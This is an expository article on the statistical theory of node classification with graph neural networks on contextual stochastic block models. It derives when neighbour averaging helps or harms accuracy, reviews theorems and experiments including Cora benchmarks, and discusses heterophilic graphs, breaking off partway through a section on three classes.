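# Graph neural networks on stochastic block models: the statistical theory of node classification and what it predicts about generalisation

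## The block model with node features, and the networks studied on it

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which consists of nodes and the links between them, and usually a list of numbers for each node, called its features. One of the main uses of these networks is node classification, which means predicting the class of every node from the features, the links and the known classes of some of the nodes. In a social network the classes might be political affiliations, and in a citation network the topics of papers. Most graph neural networks work by message passing, in which each layer updates the representation of each node from those of its neighbours. The statistical theory of node classification studies how many nodes these networks misclassify, and why. It mostly uses random graphs with planted classes, because on these one can calculate the error and compare it with the lowest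 error that any method could reach.

### Papers that cite one another

Cora, the standard small example, has 2,708 scientific papers in seven classes and 5,429 citation links between papers. Each paper has 1,433 numerical features that describe its words. Papers mostly cite others in their own class, a property known as homophily. In a heterophilic graph, most links connect nodes in different classes.

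Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, revealed the classes of 20 papers per topic, 140 in all, and predicted those of 1,000 others. A neural network that used only the words got 55.1% of them right. Label propagation, which spreads the known classes along the citations and ignores the words, got 68.0%. Their graph convolutional network (GCN), which uses both, got 81.5%. Each layer of it computes

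$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(S\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the representations at layer l, one row per node, and H⁽⁰⁾ is the feature matrix X. W⁽ˡ⁾ is a matrix of trained weights, and σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph enters only through S, which is the adjacency matrix A plus the identity matrix I, with each row divided by its sum. A has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and adding I makes every node count as its own neighbour. Multiplying by S replaces each node's numbers with the mean over itself and its neighbours. (Kipf and Welling divided by the square roots of the neighbour counts at both ends of a link, which gives a slightly different weighting.) Training does not change S, and "convolution" refers to this averaging with fixed weights.

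Theory mostly deals with smaller networks. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, studied a single-layer GCN, which averages once, forms a weighted sum SXw + b and converts it to a probability. Replacing S with the identity matrix gives ordinary logistic regression on the features, the features-only baseline against which most of the theory measures a GCN. The graph-only baseline is any method that uses only links and known classes, such as label propagation.

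The other widely used network is the linear GCN. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) removes the nonlinear functions between the layers and merges the weight matrices into one, which reduces the network to SᴷXΘ. This amounts to averaging the features K times, then fitting a linear classifier with weights Θ. With two classes, Θ is a single vector w and fitting it is a convex problem, which is a large part of why theory has gone furthest with this version. Shi, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, use a general form P(A)Xw, where P is any polynomial, for instance A + cI with an adjustable self-loop c. They object to the word "linear", which is still in use, because A and X are both data and the output depends on their product.

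### Why a data model

Using the citations as well as the words added 26 points to the accuracy on Cora. Classical learning theory can try to explain such a result by bounding the gap between the error on labelled nodes and the error on the rest. The bound depends on the richness of the network's family of possible classifiers. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar (2021), in *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, showed that the VC dimension of a GCN with ReLU is at most the smaller of the rank of S and the width of the last hidden layer. For a two-class problem with 140 labels, the number used on Cora, and the hidden width of 16 that Kipf and Welling used, the resulting bound on the gap at 95% confidence is 2.4, which is uninformative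 because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Esser and colleagues got further with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random labels. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on how the data are distributed, which *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats as the fundamental difference between the two. To learn about the graph's role, they had to assume a distribution for it, and they chose a random graph with two planted classes. In simulations with 500 nodes and 100 labels, the measured gap followed the bound's trends as they varied the graph's size, the number of labels and the agreement between graph and features. The bound's values fell outside the range from 0 to 1, so they could plot only its shape. The bound also grows exponentially with depth, while the measured gap rose for about three layers and then began to level off.

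Duranthon and Zdeborová (2024), in *Asymptotic generalization error of a single-layer graph convolutional network*, add that this bound increases with the number of nodes, so it guarantees nothing on a large graph. In their review *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026) say the underlying problem is that such bounds do not adapt to the training process. They contrast these bounds with work that assumes a random model of the data and calculates the error directly.

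### The contextual stochastic block model

Most of this work uses a model that combines two older ones. The first, the stochastic block model, comes from sociology in the 1980s and generates a graph with hidden classes. In its simplest form, each of n nodes is independently given a class yᵢ of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each pair of nodes is then linked, independently of all other pairs, with probability p if their classes agree and q if they differ. The graph is homophilic if p > q and heterophilic if p < q. If p = q, the links carry no information about the classes.

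The contextual stochastic block model (CSBM) adds features. Each node receives a vector of m numbers,

$$x_i = \zeta\, y_i\, v + z_i,$$

where v is a fixed direction of length 1 and zᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. One class centres on ζv, the other on −ζv, and the feature signal ζ is half the distance between the two centres in units of the noise. Given the classes, the links and the features are independent, so each is a separate piece of evidence.

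The name and the standard form come from Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Models*. Their example was a network of political blogs from the 2004 US presidential election, where one can guess a blog's leaning from the blogs it links to or the words it uses, and should do better with both. They aimed to find the two groups without any labels, and their main result is a threshold on the combined signal below which this is impossible. Similar models existed earlier. Lu and Sen (2020), who proved the threshold for graphs with few links per node in *Contextual Stochastic Block Model*, credit the framework to an earlier paper with low-dimensional features, and *An $\ell_p$ theory of PCA and spectral clustering* (2020) lists others from 2016 and 2017. In *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023) study the version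 with some labels known, which is the one that matters for neural networks.

A tiny instance fits in a table. Take eight nodes, four in each class, with p = 1/2 and q = 1/8. There are 12 pairs within classes and 16 across, so one expects six links of the former kind and two of the latter. Give each node a single feature with ζ = 1. A plausible draw looks like this:

| Node | Class | Feature | Linked to | Mean over the node and its neighbours |
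|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 1.9 | 2, 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | + | 0.4 | 1, 5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | + | −0.3 | 1, 4 | 0.77 |
| 4 | + | 0.7 | 3, 7 | −0.13 |
| 5 | − | −1.4 | 2, 6 | −0.27 |
| 6 | − | 0.2 | 5, 8 | −1.10 |
| 7 | − | −0.8 | 4, 8 | −0.73 |
| 8 | − | −2.1 | 6, 7 | −0.90 |

Classifying by the sign of the feature gets nodes 3 and 6 wrong. On average, this rule misclassifies a share Φ(−ζ) of the nodes, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian; for ζ = 1 that is 16%. One graph convolution corrects both nodes, because their neighbours lie on the correct side, but it misclassifies node 4, which has a weak feature and a link to the other class. For the graph-only baseline, suppose the classes of nodes 1 and 8 are known. Spreading them along the links classifies nodes 2, 3, 6 and 7 correctly but leaves nodes 4 and 5 tied, because each has one neighbour in each class.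 Their own features would break both ties correctly, so in this example a method that weights features and links well gets all eight nodes right, unlike a plain average.

### One notation for many papers

Write D for the average number of links per node, which is n(p + q)/2 in a large graph. The edge signal γ = (p − q)/(p + q) measures how strongly a single link favours the same class. Its sign is positive under homophily and negative under heterophily. Deshpande and colleagues use a different pair of parameters, D and λ, and set

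$$p=\frac{D+\lambda\sqrt{D}}{n},\qquad q=\frac{D-\lambda\sqrt{D}}{n}.$$

The difference p − q is then 2λ√D/n and the sum p + q is 2D/n. Dividing one by the other gives γ = λ/√D, or

$$\lambda=\gamma\sqrt{D}.$$

This combination keeps appearing because λ is the signal-to-noise ratio of a node's neighbourhood. In a large sparse graph, a node has about D(1 + γ)/2 neighbours in its own class and D(1 − γ)/2 in the other, both Poisson-distributed. The difference between these two counts has mean γD and standard deviation √D, and the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is λ. A graph with D = 4 and γ = 0.6 therefore has the same λ, 1.2, as one with D = 100 and γ = 0.12. The square λ² = γ²D is also called the Kesten–Stigum ratio, κ. When D is a sizeable share of n, the later papers by Duranthon and Zdeborová also divide λ by √(1 − D/n), which is close to 1 in any sparse graph.

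When the number of features grows with the number of nodes, papers usually replace ζ with μ and α, where α = n/m. The features are then xᵢ = √(μ/n)·yᵢu + zᵢ, where u has m independent standard Gaussian entries. The length of u is close to √m, so ζ² = μ/α. The features contribute μ²/α to the combined signal, which equals αζ⁴. For example, if there are twice as many nodes as features and ζ = 1, then μ = 2 and the features contribute 2.

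Papers in this area use the same few letters for different things, so the table translates between their notations. The symbol ρ stands for the share of nodes whose class is known in training.

| Work | Graph | Features | Letters with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | link probabilities c_in/n = p and c_out/n = q; d = D; same λ | same μ | γ is α; p is m |
| Lu and Sen | a/n = p and b/n = q; d = D; same λ | same μ | γ is α; p is m |
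| Baranwal and colleagues | same p, q and D; Γ = γ | distance between class means = 2ζ/√m | d is m; μ is one of the class means |
| Esser and colleagues | same p and q | length of μ, divided by σ, = ζ | m is the number of labelled nodes; d is the number of features; Γ is the agreement between graph classes and feature classes |
| Shi and colleagues | d = D; same λ; directed and undirected | same μ | α is m/n, the inverse; γ is α; τ is ρ |
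| Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023) | d = D; same λ | same μ and α | P is m |
| Duranthon and Zdeborová (2024) | d = D; λ for a directed graph | same μ and α | M is m |
| Ayday and colleagues | same p and q; graph signal-to-noise ratio = √2·λ | length of μ = ζ | m is the number of labelled nodes |

The symbols γ and α are the most likely to confuse readers. In *An $\ell_p$ theory of PCA and spectral clustering*, for example, α is the probability of a link within a class.

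The graph signal λ also needs a correction when the graph is directed. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2024) draw the link from i to j independently of the link from j to i, which makes the calculations easier. Each pair of nodes then supplies two observations instead of one. Merging the two directions produces an undirected graph with the same γ and 2D links per node, so its graph signal is γ√(2D) = √2·λ, and λ² doubles. A directed graph at λ = 1 therefore carries as much information as an undirected graph at λ = 1.41, and comparing accuracy curves between the two cases requires rescaling λ by √2 in one of them. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2025) treats both cases, and merging the directions is one of the changes that bring its network close to the best possible accuracy.

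### How the graph and the features grow

Nearly all the theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, and the answers depend on what else grows with it.

One common assumption about the links, used by Baranwal and colleagues, is that D grows faster than log² n while γ stays away from zero. Every node then has close to the average number of neighbours, so averaging reduces the noise by nearly the same factor everywhere. But λ = γ√D goes to infinity, so knowing the classes of a node's neighbours would almost certainly determine its own. A second assumption also lets D grow but holds λ fixed, so that γ shrinks like 1/√D. Each link then carries less and less information, and even the whole neighbourhood leaves a node's class uncertain. Deshpande and colleagues proved that in this limit one can replace the adjacency matrix with a matrix of Gaussian noise plus a weak signal from the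 classes, and the exact calculations rely on replacements of this kind. Both assumptions are called "large degree", although they describe very different problems. Shi and colleagues argue that the fixed-λ version is closer to real tasks, which are neither trivial nor hopeless.

The remaining option keeps D constant. A fraction of about e⁻ᴰ of the nodes then has no links (2% for D = 4), and these nodes can be classified only from their own features. Real citation graphs are similarly sparse. By the counts in Kipf and Welling, Cora has D ≈ 4.0, against log² n ≈ 62 for its size. Citeseer and Pubmed, the paper's other two citation graphs, have about 2.8 and 4.5 links per node.

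Training has to find the direction v in feature space that separates the classes. Multiplying each labelled node's features by its class and averaging gives ζv plus noise of length about √(m/(ρn)). If m is small relative to n and ρ does not vanish, the noise becomes negligible and v is effectively known. Baranwal and colleagues assume this, with n growing faster than m log m. If m is proportional to n, the noise remains, and exact equations give the error in terms of α, μ and ρ. With Cora's 1,433 features and 140 labels, the noise would have length 3.2, which is large compared with any ζ that leaves the task non-trivial. Cora's features are word data and not Gaussian, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the proportional regime fits better. The value of α is about 1.9 for Cora, 0.9 for Citeseer and 39 for Pubmed.

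The main questions about these networks have their answers in different corners:

| Question | Links per node | Features |
|---|---|---|
| What one step of averaging does | D above log² n, γ fixed | m small relative to n |
| Links across classes | D above log² n with γ fixed; D growing with λ fixed | both |
| Nonlinear layers and attention | D above log² n, γ fixed | m small relative to n |
| Best accuracy of any method | D constant; D growing with λ fixed | m proportional to n |
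| Exact error of a trained linear GCN | D growing, λ fixed | m proportional to n |
| Depth and oversmoothing, the loss of class information through repeated averaging | D growing | both |
| Networks for graphs with few links | D constant | both |

Applying a result from one row to another requires further argument. The calculation of the exact error curves formally assumes that D is of order n, but Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025) found that it agrees with simulations with 10,000 nodes and D = 30. This agreement does not show whether D = 4 is also large enough.

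### What counts as success

Papers on the CSBM also disagree, mostly without saying so, about what it means for a network to work.

The most demanding standard is linear separability, which requires a flat boundary that puts every node on the correct side. For n nodes with clear directions and no graph, this needs ζ to be about √(2 log n), which is about 4 for Cora's 2,708 nodes. With ζ = 2, the features-only rule would already classify 97.7% of the nodes correctly but would still misplace about 60. So a theorem in which the data "become separable" after a convolution is about the last few misclassified nodes, and a method can fail this standard and still have high accuracy. The standard can also be too easy. With more features than nodes, a boundary almost surely exists for any assignment of classes, even a random one, which is why Baranwal and colleagues need many more nodes than features.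 Training also may not find a boundary that exists. Ayday and colleagues point out that the exact-recovery theorems for one-layer networks hold for particular fixed weights.

A weaker standard requires only that the fraction of misclassified nodes goes to zero or, when the signal is too weak for any method to achieve this, that it is as low as possible. The natural benchmark here is the Bayes-optimal accuracy, the highest expected accuracy a method can reach when given the model's true parameters.

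Neither standard specifies which nodes the error is measured on. In the transductive setting, which is used for Cora, there is one graph, and training uses all of its links and features and the classes of a share ρ of its nodes. The remaining nodes are the test nodes. Their features still affect training, because they are included in the averages of their labelled neighbours. Shi and colleagues and Duranthon and Zdeborová (2024) calculate error in this setting and report both the loss and the share of wrong signs. A network can do badly on the first and well on the second. With very strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the network's outputs shrink towards zero, so its loss is no better than that of a constant zero output, but most of the signs, and hence most of the predicted classes, are correct.

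The inductive setting tests the trained weights on a new graph. Baranwal and colleagues proved that, in their regime, their one-layer GCN generalises to the new graph even if it has a different number of nodes and different values of p and q. The class means must be the same, γ must again stay away from zero, and the new graph must have more than log² n links per node. The loss on the new graph then falls exponentially with the distance between the class means times the new graph's γ, at a rate set by the allowed size of the weights. The weights transfer because the best boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the line joining the two class means, which does not depend on p or q. They would misclassify nodes on a heterophilic new graph, since averaging over neighbours from the other class moves each node to the wrong side of a boundary fitted under homophily.

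## What one step of neighbour averaging does to signal and noise

One graph convolution on the eight-node graph corrected nodes 3 and 6 but introduced an error at node 4. In a large graph this happens to thousands of nodes at once, and averaging helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. A Gaussian approximation gives a formula for this balance that we can work out by hand. The derivation below is heuristic, not a published theorem, but most of its ingredients come from the literature, and it makes it easier to see what the theorems leave out.

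### The derivation

Suppose one already knows the direction v that separates the classes. Each node's features then reduce to one number, ζyᵢ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the sign of that number matches the class with probability Φ(ζ). Now throw the node's own number away and put the mean of its D neighbours' numbers in its place. (The self-loop that GCNs add comes in further down.)

Take a node of class +1. Each neighbour is in class +1 with probability p/(p + q), which equals (1 + γ)/2, and in class −1 with probability (1 − γ)/2. The expected number at a neighbour is therefore

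$$\zeta\,\frac{1+\gamma}{2}-\zeta\,\frac{1-\gamma}{2}=\gamma\zeta .$$

The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so averaging over neighbours from both classes moves the two class centres from ±ζ to ±γζ. If 80% of links stay within a class, γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the gap between the centres shrinks by 40%.

Averaging also reduces the noise. The mean of D independent noise terms of variance 1 has variance 1/D, so the standard deviation of the feature noise falls by a factor of √D. If nothing else happened, the feature signal would go from ζ to γ√D·ζ, which is λζ, and averaging would help whenever λ is above 1.

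But the neighbours' classes are random too. One node of class +1 may have 14 of its 20 neighbours in its own class and another only 9, so their averages will differ even if the features contain no noise. A neighbour's class centre is either +ζ or −ζ, with mean γζ and mean square ζ², so its variance is ζ²(1 − γ²). Averaging over D neighbours reduces this variance to ζ²(1 − γ²)/D. Raw features do not have this source of variance. It grows with ζ, so a neighbour from the other class does more harm when the features are clearer.

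Adding the two variances and dividing the new class centre by the new standard deviation gives the signal after one step,

$$\zeta'=\frac{\gamma\sqrt{D}\,\zeta}{\sqrt{1+\zeta^2(1-\gamma^2)}},$$

and, with enough neighbours for the average to be roughly Gaussian, an accuracy of Φ(ζ′). For a homophilic graph, averaging therefore beats the raw features exactly when

$$\gamma^2 D>1+\zeta^2(1-\gamma^2).$$

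If γ is negative, averaging flips the classes, and the same condition applies once the classifier flips them back. The left-hand side of the condition is λ², the Kesten–Stigum ratio, which does not depend on the features. The right-hand side is close to 1 for weak features and rises with ζ² for strong ones.

### Three graphs, and what the self-loop changes

| D, γ, ζ | γ²D | Needed | Features only | Neighbours only | Node and neighbours averaged | Best weighting of the two |
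|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0.6, 0.5 | 7.2 | 1.16 | 69% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| 20, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 69% | 66% | 69% | 74% |
| 10, 0.3, 3 | 0.9 | 9.19 | 99.9% | 83% | 89% | 99.9% |

With weak features and strong homophily, averaging helps a lot, and more than about three neighbours would have been enough for it to help. With γ = 0.2, only 12 of a node's 20 neighbours are in its own class on average, and averaging would need 31 neighbours to match using no averaging.

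On the graph with D = 10 and ζ = 3, averaging raises the misclassification rate from about one node in 700 to more than one in six. Ten neighbours are few for a Gaussian approximation, but summing exactly over the possible class splits of the ten gives an accuracy of 82.3%, close to the formula's 82.6%. Better features would hardly help. As ζ grows, ζ′ levels off at γ√D/√(1 − γ²), which is the signal in a majority vote among the neighbours' true classes, and with ten neighbours and γ = 0.3 such a vote is right only 83% of the time. Averaging without a self-loop can never do better than that vote, because it discards the node's own feature, which is the most informative one here.

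A self-loop puts some of it back. The sum over a node and its D neighbours has mean ζ(1 + γD) and variance D + 1 + Dζ²(1 − γ²), and the condition for averaging to help becomes

$$2\gamma+\gamma^2 D>1+\zeta^2(1-\gamma^2).$$

The self-loop therefore adds 2γ to the left-hand side. This is almost enough for the graph with γ = 0.2, but it helps little on the graph with ζ = 3, where the node's own highly informative feature gets a weight of only one eleventh.

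The last column lets the classifier choose that weight. Given the class, a node's own number and its neighbours' average are independent, so under the best linear weighting their signals combine to √(ζ² + ζ′²), which is never below ζ. With γ = 0.2 this gives 74%, better than either source alone, so the links in that graph carry information that a plain average wastes. The fixed weighting harms accuracy in these examples because it gives a node's own features no more weight than any neighbour's, however good the node's own features are.

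### The noise from the neighbours' classes

Several analyses of the CSBM account for the shrinking gap and the falling feature noise but leave out the noise from the neighbours' random classes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, call the first effect mixing and the second denoising, and derive the classification error from a z-score that corresponds to ζ′. They calculate the gap by replacing the graph with its expected value, and bound the resulting approximation error by a constant over √(n(p + q)). This bound is of order 1/√D, the same order as the feature noise left after averaging, so it is not negligible.

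Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved a version of the help-or-harm condition in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* They compared the largest-margin linear classifier on raw features with the one on averaged features, and found that averaging helps a node with more than (p + q)²/(p − q)² = 1/γ² neighbours. This is the condition above without the ζ² term, so the two agree when features are weak but differ when features are strong. For example, a node with D = 20, γ = 0.4 and ζ = 2 has about three times the neighbours that Ma and colleagues require. Averaging would raise its accuracy from 97.7% to 99.98% if there were no class noise, but with class noise its accuracy falls to 95.7%.

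Luan, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Graph Neural Networks Help with Node Classification?*, use a variant of the CSBM with no class noise. Every node of a class has the same number of neighbours and the same mix of classes among them, and they allow fractional counts to make their curves smooth. In the third graph of the table, every node would then have 6.5 neighbours of its own class and 3.5 of the other, and averaging would leave accuracy at 99.8%. Practically all of the drop to 83% in the standard CSBM comes from nodes whose neighbourhoods happen to be worse than average. The simplification may do no harm for the other questions they built the variant to study, such as classes with unequal variance, but it removes the main reason not to average, which matters when deciding whether to average at all.

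*Global Minima, Recoverability Thresholds, and Higher-Order Structure in GNNS* (2023) keeps this noise by treating the numbers of same-class and other-class neighbours as separate Poisson variables. Once the graph is fixed, the output is Gaussian, and the accuracy is the chance that its sign matches the class. Letting the number of neighbours vary in this way makes the accuracy slightly lower than the formula for ζ′ suggests. The sum has the same sign as the average, and its variance is now D(1 + ζ²), so the 1 − γ² under the root becomes 1. For D = 10, γ = 0.3 and ζ = 3, this lowers the estimated accuracy from 83% to 82%.

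*Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* (2024), which studies several rounds of a modified convolution, also finds a ceiling that depends only on the graph. Its bound on the share of misclassified nodes has two terms. The first depends on the features and shrinks with every round. The second is a constant divided by γ²np, which neither better features nor more rounds reduce. Since np lies between D and 2D in a homophilic graph, this term is small only if γ²D is large.

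### Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath's theorem

The best-known result on one step of averaging, by Baranwal and colleagues, concerns when the labelled nodes are linearly separable, first with the raw features and then after one convolution with self-loops. They give the noise a variance of 1/m in each coordinate, so the distance between the class means is 2ζ/√m. Their Theorem 1 has three parts, in which K is any constant.

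| Data | Distance between class means | In terms of ζ | Result, with high probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | at most K/√m | at most a constant | no boundary separates the classes |
| After one convolution | far above log n/√(mn(p + q)) | far above log n/√D | a boundary separates them |
| After one convolution | at most of order 1/√(mD) | at most of order 1/√D | no single boundary separates them on all of N independent graphs |

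The threshold thus moves from order 1/√m to order 1/√(mD), up to a logarithmic factor. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about √D, so the class means can be closer by the same factor.

The result on raw features shows only where separation fails, and the authors expect the true threshold to be higher, at a distance of order √(log m/m). Even so, the proved bounds alone show that for feature signals between roughly log n/√D and a constant, the averaged features can separate the classes and the raw features cannot.

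The theorem also covers the training loss, which is the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes with weights of length at most R. If the class means are within K/√m of each other, the loss on raw features stays above a positive constant for all such weights. After the convolution, the minimum loss is at most about exp(−Rγζ/√m).

For raw features, the proof is by contradiction. If a boundary separated the data, the noise of every labelled node in at least one class would have to stay below K/2 along the boundary's normal direction. For a fixed direction, the probability of this is exponentially small in n, because each node independently has a fair chance of exceeding K/2. A grid of about exp(m log m) directions approximates all the others closely enough. When n grows faster than m log m, the probability that any direction in the grid meets the condition still tends to zero, so with high probability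 no boundary separates the data.

To show that the classes are linearly separable after a convolution, it is enough to find one boundary that separates them, and Baranwal and colleagues use the perpendicular bisector between the class means. With more than log² n links per node, every node has close to the average number of neighbours and the average mix of classes, so the averaged features of all nodes in a class share one centre. In units of the raw noise's standard deviation, that centre is γζ from the boundary, and the noise around it has standard deviation 1/√D. The largest of n such noise terms is about √(2 log n/D), which is too small to carry a node across the boundary when ζ is far above log n/√D.

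For the failure result, the graph must be sparse enough that two nodes share few neighbours. Their averaged noise terms are then nearly independent, and the largest of them does reach order √(log n/D). If ζ is only of order 1/√D, some node lands on the wrong side of the boundary. Ruling out all directions at once requires N independent graphs with N log n well above m log m, which is why this part of the theorem concerns one boundary for many graphs.

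### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem never warns of harm, and its assumptions are the reason.

It requires p and q to be well above log² n/n and γ to stay away from zero, so γ²D grows faster than log² n. By the condition derived above, averaging can then be harmful only if ζ is larger than order log n. But ζ = √(2 log n) is already enough for the features to classify every node correctly, so neither method makes any mistakes in the region where averaging is theoretically harmful.

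For a graph of 10,000 nodes, log² n is 85, while the two harmful rows of the table have only 20 and 10 links per node. If D rises to 850 with γ and ζ unchanged, γ²D becomes 34 in the first of these rows and 77 in the second, above the required 1.24 and 9.19, so averaging helps in both. A γ of 0.2 or 0.3 does not by itself violate the assumption, since any fixed positive value is allowed. But a reader cannot use a theorem about the limit to judge whether one finite graph is large enough, and can use the condition γ²D > 1 + ζ²(1 − γ²) to do so at least roughly.

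The assumption on the number of links is the more restrictive of the two graph assumptions in practice, since it rules out citation graphs such as Cora. Baranwal and colleagues name graphs with a constant number of links per node as an open problem. The assumption on γ rules out the fixed-λ setting, where averaging both helps and harms however large the graph is. *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* relaxes the assumption on γ by letting it shrink with n for its normalised convolution, provided γ stays above order √(log n/(np)).

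The theorem assumes that n grows faster than m log m because the failure results would be false if there were more features than labelled nodes. This assumption also means that the theorem does not address how well a network estimates v from few labels. The theorem further assumes that n stays below some power of m, which the grid argument uses.

### Carrying the weights to a new graph

Theorem 2 is the guarantee that the trained weights carry over to a new graph with the same class means. If γ′ is the new graph's edge signal, the loss there is at most a constant times

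$$\exp\left(-R\,\gamma'\,\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt m}\,(1-o(1))\right).$$

The simulations set both R and m to 60. With ζ = 1, the exponential is then 0.006 for γ′ = 0.67 and 0.46 for γ′ = 0.1. The second value is not far below 0.69, the loss of a classifier that always outputs one half.

Since the perpendicular bisector does not depend on p or q, the proof only has to show that training ends up close to it. The trained weights have a loss no higher than the bisector's, so they must place both averaged class centres at least as far from the boundary as the bisector does. Averaging multiplies the distance between the centres by γ, but this factor appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The trained weight vector, whose length is at most R, must therefore have the largest possible inner product with the vector joining the class means, so it must point along that vector. On the new graph,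 the averaged centres lie on the same line, at ±γ′ζ on either side of the same midpoint.

The guarantee bounds the averaging classifier's loss on the new graph but does not compare it with the loss of a classifier that ignores the graph. If γ′ is small, the weights transfer well, but averaging can still do worse than ignoring the graph.

### Experiments on noisy graphs

Simulations by Baranwal and colleagues show this. They trained on graphs of 400 nodes with 60 features, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, which makes D about 120 and γ 0.67, and tested on graphs with other values of p and q. When ζ was 1, the convolution gave much lower test error than logistic regression on the features, even with q close to p. When ζ was 8, it did well only while q was much smaller than p. As q approached p, its error rose and eventually exceeded that of logistic regression.

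This pattern is expected because the right-hand side, 1 + ζ²(1 − γ²), is at most 2 for ζ = 1 but can reach 65 for ζ = 8. It is also easy to check directly. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, a node expects 100 neighbours in its own class and 80 in the other. The difference has a standard deviation of about 10, so around 2% of nodes have more neighbours in the wrong class. For these nodes the average favours the wrong class however clear the features are, whereas a classifier using the raw features at ζ = 8 would make practically no errors.

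Two further simulations trace the training and test loss on the same kind of graph. In the first, with p and q as in training, the convolution gave a lower loss once the distance between the means exceeded about 0.035, or ζ ≈ 0.14, where the raw features classify only 56% of nodes correctly. The second varied the density, with ζ fixed at 1 and q at 0.2p. Below p = log² n/n, which is 0.09 for 400 nodes, the convolution did as poorly as logistic regression. But the loss was plotted on a logarithmic scale, where a moderate gain is hard to see next to an exponentially small loss. At five links per node, far below the assumed density, the calculation with a self-loop and a varying number of neighbours gives an accuracy of about 90%, against 84% for the features alone.

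The experiments on real data used Cora, Pubmed and a network of 2,277 Wikipedia pages. Each classifier was trained to separate one class from all the others, then tested with the same weights after random links were added between that class and the rest. Words and labels stayed the same. The labelled share of nodes on each side of the split was about 5% to 9% on Cora, under 0.5% on Pubmed and nearly half on the Wikipedia network.

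For five of the six classifiers in the paper's main text, the convolution had the lower error on the original graph, but it could lose that advantage with enough added links. Extra cross-class links raise D, but they lower γ enough that γ²D falls. A node with 3.2 neighbours in its own class and 0.8 in the other has γ²D = 1.44. Tripling the cross-class links reduces this to 0.11.

In the sixth classifier the convolution was worse at every noise level, including with no added noise. The error was low with and without it, around 8%, and the paper's suggested explanation is that the features there are already close to separable. The condition is harder to meet when the features are more separable, but perhaps not by enough to explain this result. With two balanced classes, an error of 8% would mean ζ ≈ 1.4, and the γ²D needed for averaging to help would then be at most 3, which is not hard to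 reach in a dense or strongly homophilic graph. But one class against all the rest is not a balanced problem, and the links may also be a poorer guide to that class than to the others.

None of these graphs tests the theorem itself. The theorem requires the number of nodes to be well above m log m, where m is the number of features. For Cora, m log m is about 10,400, nearly four times its number of nodes. The Wikipedia network has more features than nodes. Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes and 500 features, comes closer to meeting this requirement, but it has only 4.5 links per node, far below log² n, which is 98.

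## Graphs that link different classes, and graphs that disagree with the features

The condition for averaging to help, γ²D > 1 + ζ²(1 − γ²), depends on the edge signal γ only through its square, so it makes no difference whether links favour the same class or the other one. Much of the literature held instead that GCNs need homophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) argues that a GCN on a heterophilic graph averages a node's features with those of neighbours mostly from other classes, so linked nodes end up with similar representations and the classifier can no longer tell the classes apart.

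On synthetic graphs based on Cora, when 70% of links stayed within a class, a GCN classified 85% of nodes correctly and a network that used only the features classified 72% correctly. When only 10% of links stayed within a class, the GCN's accuracy fell to 37%, compared with 75% for the features-only network.

### Two classes

The argument fails because averaging doesn't always make linked nodes alike. If every link joins a node in one class to a node in the other, averaging over neighbours only swaps the class centres, and the classifier can swap them back. Ma and colleagues give an example of this kind in which a GCN classifies every node correctly at any depth.

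The formulas of the previous section give the accuracy for any γ. For D = 20 and ζ = 0.5, where the features alone get 69%:

| γ | Links within a class | Neighbours only | Node and neighbours averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 5% | 98% | 97% |
| −0.6 | 20% | 89% | 87% |
| −0.2 | 40% | 66% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 98% | 98% |

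The bad case is γ near 0, because the threshold for weak features is 1/γ² neighbours, which is below two at γ = ±0.8 but 100 at γ = ±0.1.

The self-loop breaks the symmetry because, under heterophily, a node's own feature counteracts the mean of its neighbours' features. The two cancel at γ = −1/D, where the class centres coincide. In a graph as sparse as Cora, with four links per node, this happens when 37.5% of links connect nodes of the same class.

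Zhu and colleagues studied this self-loop, assuming that a node's links to other classes are spread evenly over those classes. They proved that if the share of links within a class is below roughly one over the number of classes, a layer that adds a node's own features to its neighbours' tolerates smaller deviations in the data than a layer that leaves out the node's own. This is a good reason to keep a node's own features separate from the average, but it does not show that averaging over neighbours fails.

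### Three classes

With more than two classes, each class's neighbour mix describes the graph, instead of γ. The mix is the share of a class's neighbours that belong to each class. Ma and colleagues proved that after one averaging step all nodes of a class have the same expected representation, set by their mix. They also proved that the probability of a node's representation differing from the expected one by more than a given amount falls exponentially with its number of neighbours. They concluded that a GCN can work well on a heterophilic graph if the mix is consistent within each class and differs between classes.

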